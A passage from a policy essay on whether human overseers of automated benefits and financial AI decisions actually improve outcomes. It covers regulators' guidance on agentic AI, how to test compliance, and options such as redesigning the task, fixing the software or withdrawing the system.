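His evidence is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. He mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. On training, he relies on Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, but the spacecraft experiment showed that practice on a system's failures can help considerably. Many of his other examples concern predictions, such as whether a defendant will offend again. In those cases the official may know little that the algorithm does not, unlike a benefits overseer with a payslip.

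Defenders of oversight can also reply that competence standards make failure visible. False security depends on nobody measuring what overseers do, as in Poland. An agency that publishes its team's detection rate can't rely on a person's presence alone to show that its oversight works. But test results can also give false assurance. "All our overseers are certified" sounds convincing even if the team stops too few errors to justify the correct demands it cancels. The defenders' reply works only if the agency also measures outcomes.

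Another reply is that some harms need a person who can answer for the decision. Whatever the average error rate, a family that receives a wrong demand may want somebody to explain it, admit the mistake and put it right. Green himself accepts that justice in individual cases requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics or context. This is a strong reason to have a responsible official, but not to have 14 people check every demand. An overseer with 3.6 minutes per file cannot fairly be held responsible for the result, whereas an appeals officer with the power to cancel debts could explain the mistake to the family and correct it.

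The agency should justify each purpose of oversight separately. If overseers are there to catch errors, it needs evidence that they catch enough of them, as Green argues. If they are there to answer to claimants, it should check whether claimants can reach them and whether the overseers can change the decision.

### Regulators' doubts and the difficulty of testing compliance

Financial regulators have raised similar doubts. They reportedly warned that having people check individual outputs was an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, and wanted firms to make somebody responsible for the whole process in which they use it (Alexander, 2026). Alexander's report, published in May, said officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, considered it more important to retain overall accountability. Earlier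 that year, participants at roundtables summarised by the Bank of England (2026) had said that AI agents also challenged the idea of a human in the loop.

In May, Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs' AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reported that the European Banking Authority was meeting national authorities to ensure that bankers adequately oversaw work done by AI. In June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published draft guidance that treats oversight as effective only if it has a "tangible positive impact", such as better decisions, less harm or redress. Under the draft, firms assess whether their overseers are effective and investigate those who approve everything an AI agent recommends.

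The final version, in October, calls for closer oversight of riskier uses and for clear triggers that require an agent to seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The final version also drops a recommendation to treat agents as "synthetic employees", because they do not reason like people. The regulators thus object mainly to checking each output instead of managing the process. A benefits agency can meet this objection by making one senior official responsible for the combined results of software and overseers.

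An outside authority would find it hard to verify whether overseers improve decisions. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete, testable standards, almost any oversight arrangement could count as compliant. Fairness, for example, has several definitions, and no system can satisfy all of them at once. The uncertainty may be greatest for small firms that cannot afford a compliance department.

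Standards bodies are working on the problem, but a deployer can already make its claims easier to check. Before the trial, it can write down the comparison, the harm ratio and the result that would count as failure. An auditor can then test the claims against these criteria, and the deployer cannot redefine success after seeing the results.

### When competent overseers add nothing

A disappointing trial may mean that the overseers add nothing or that the sample was too small to tell. If the results are compatible with both a useful gain and none, the agency should extend the trial. If the overseers pass their tests and a large enough trial still shows no useful gain, more training is unlikely to help. The agency can instead redesign the task, or change or withdraw the system.

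**Redesigning the task.** The agency can begin by looking for the files where overseers do help. In the earlier example, 8 of the 40 demands to seasonal workers were wrong, compared with 12 of the 360 sent to everyone else. If overseers had A's rates in both groups, the results would be:

| | Wrong demands stopped | Correct demands cancelled | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal workers | 5.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
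| Everyone else | 8.4 | 34.8 | 4.1 |

At a ratio of three, checking everyone has almost no benefit, because the harm from cancelled demands in the larger group nearly offsets the gain among seasonal workers. Checking only seasonal workers' demands would more than triple the net gain and take 8 hours a day instead of 80. But 12 wrong demands a day would then go to other people unchecked, and data protection law may require a person to consider every decision. The agency could instead keep checking every file and let overseers hold demands in the larger group while they ask for documents, which would make their mistakes less harmful.

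**Changing the system.** If overseers keep correcting the same error, the agency should change the system to prevent it. Suppose seven of the 20 wrong demands arise because the software spreads a year's income evenly over twelve months. Asking for monthly payslips before calculating the debt could prevent all seven, which is half the number the whole team stops in a day. The FSB draft allows firms to respond to poor results by overseeing the system more closely or limiting it to less risky uses, but notes that these measures may be only temporary, until the firm fixes the underlying problem.

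The agency should stop using the software if neither remedy makes the combined result of the software and its overseers better than that of the procedure it would otherwise use. That alternative may be simpler software rather than people working alone. The FSB describes a large bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business and found in tests that it did not consistently outperform the existing model. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

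The bank made its decision before full deployment. A benefits agency that withdraws a system after a year will already have sent out wrong demands. Even with overseers who work at A's rates, it would send six a day, or 1,320 in a working year, and it would have to find those claimants and return their money.
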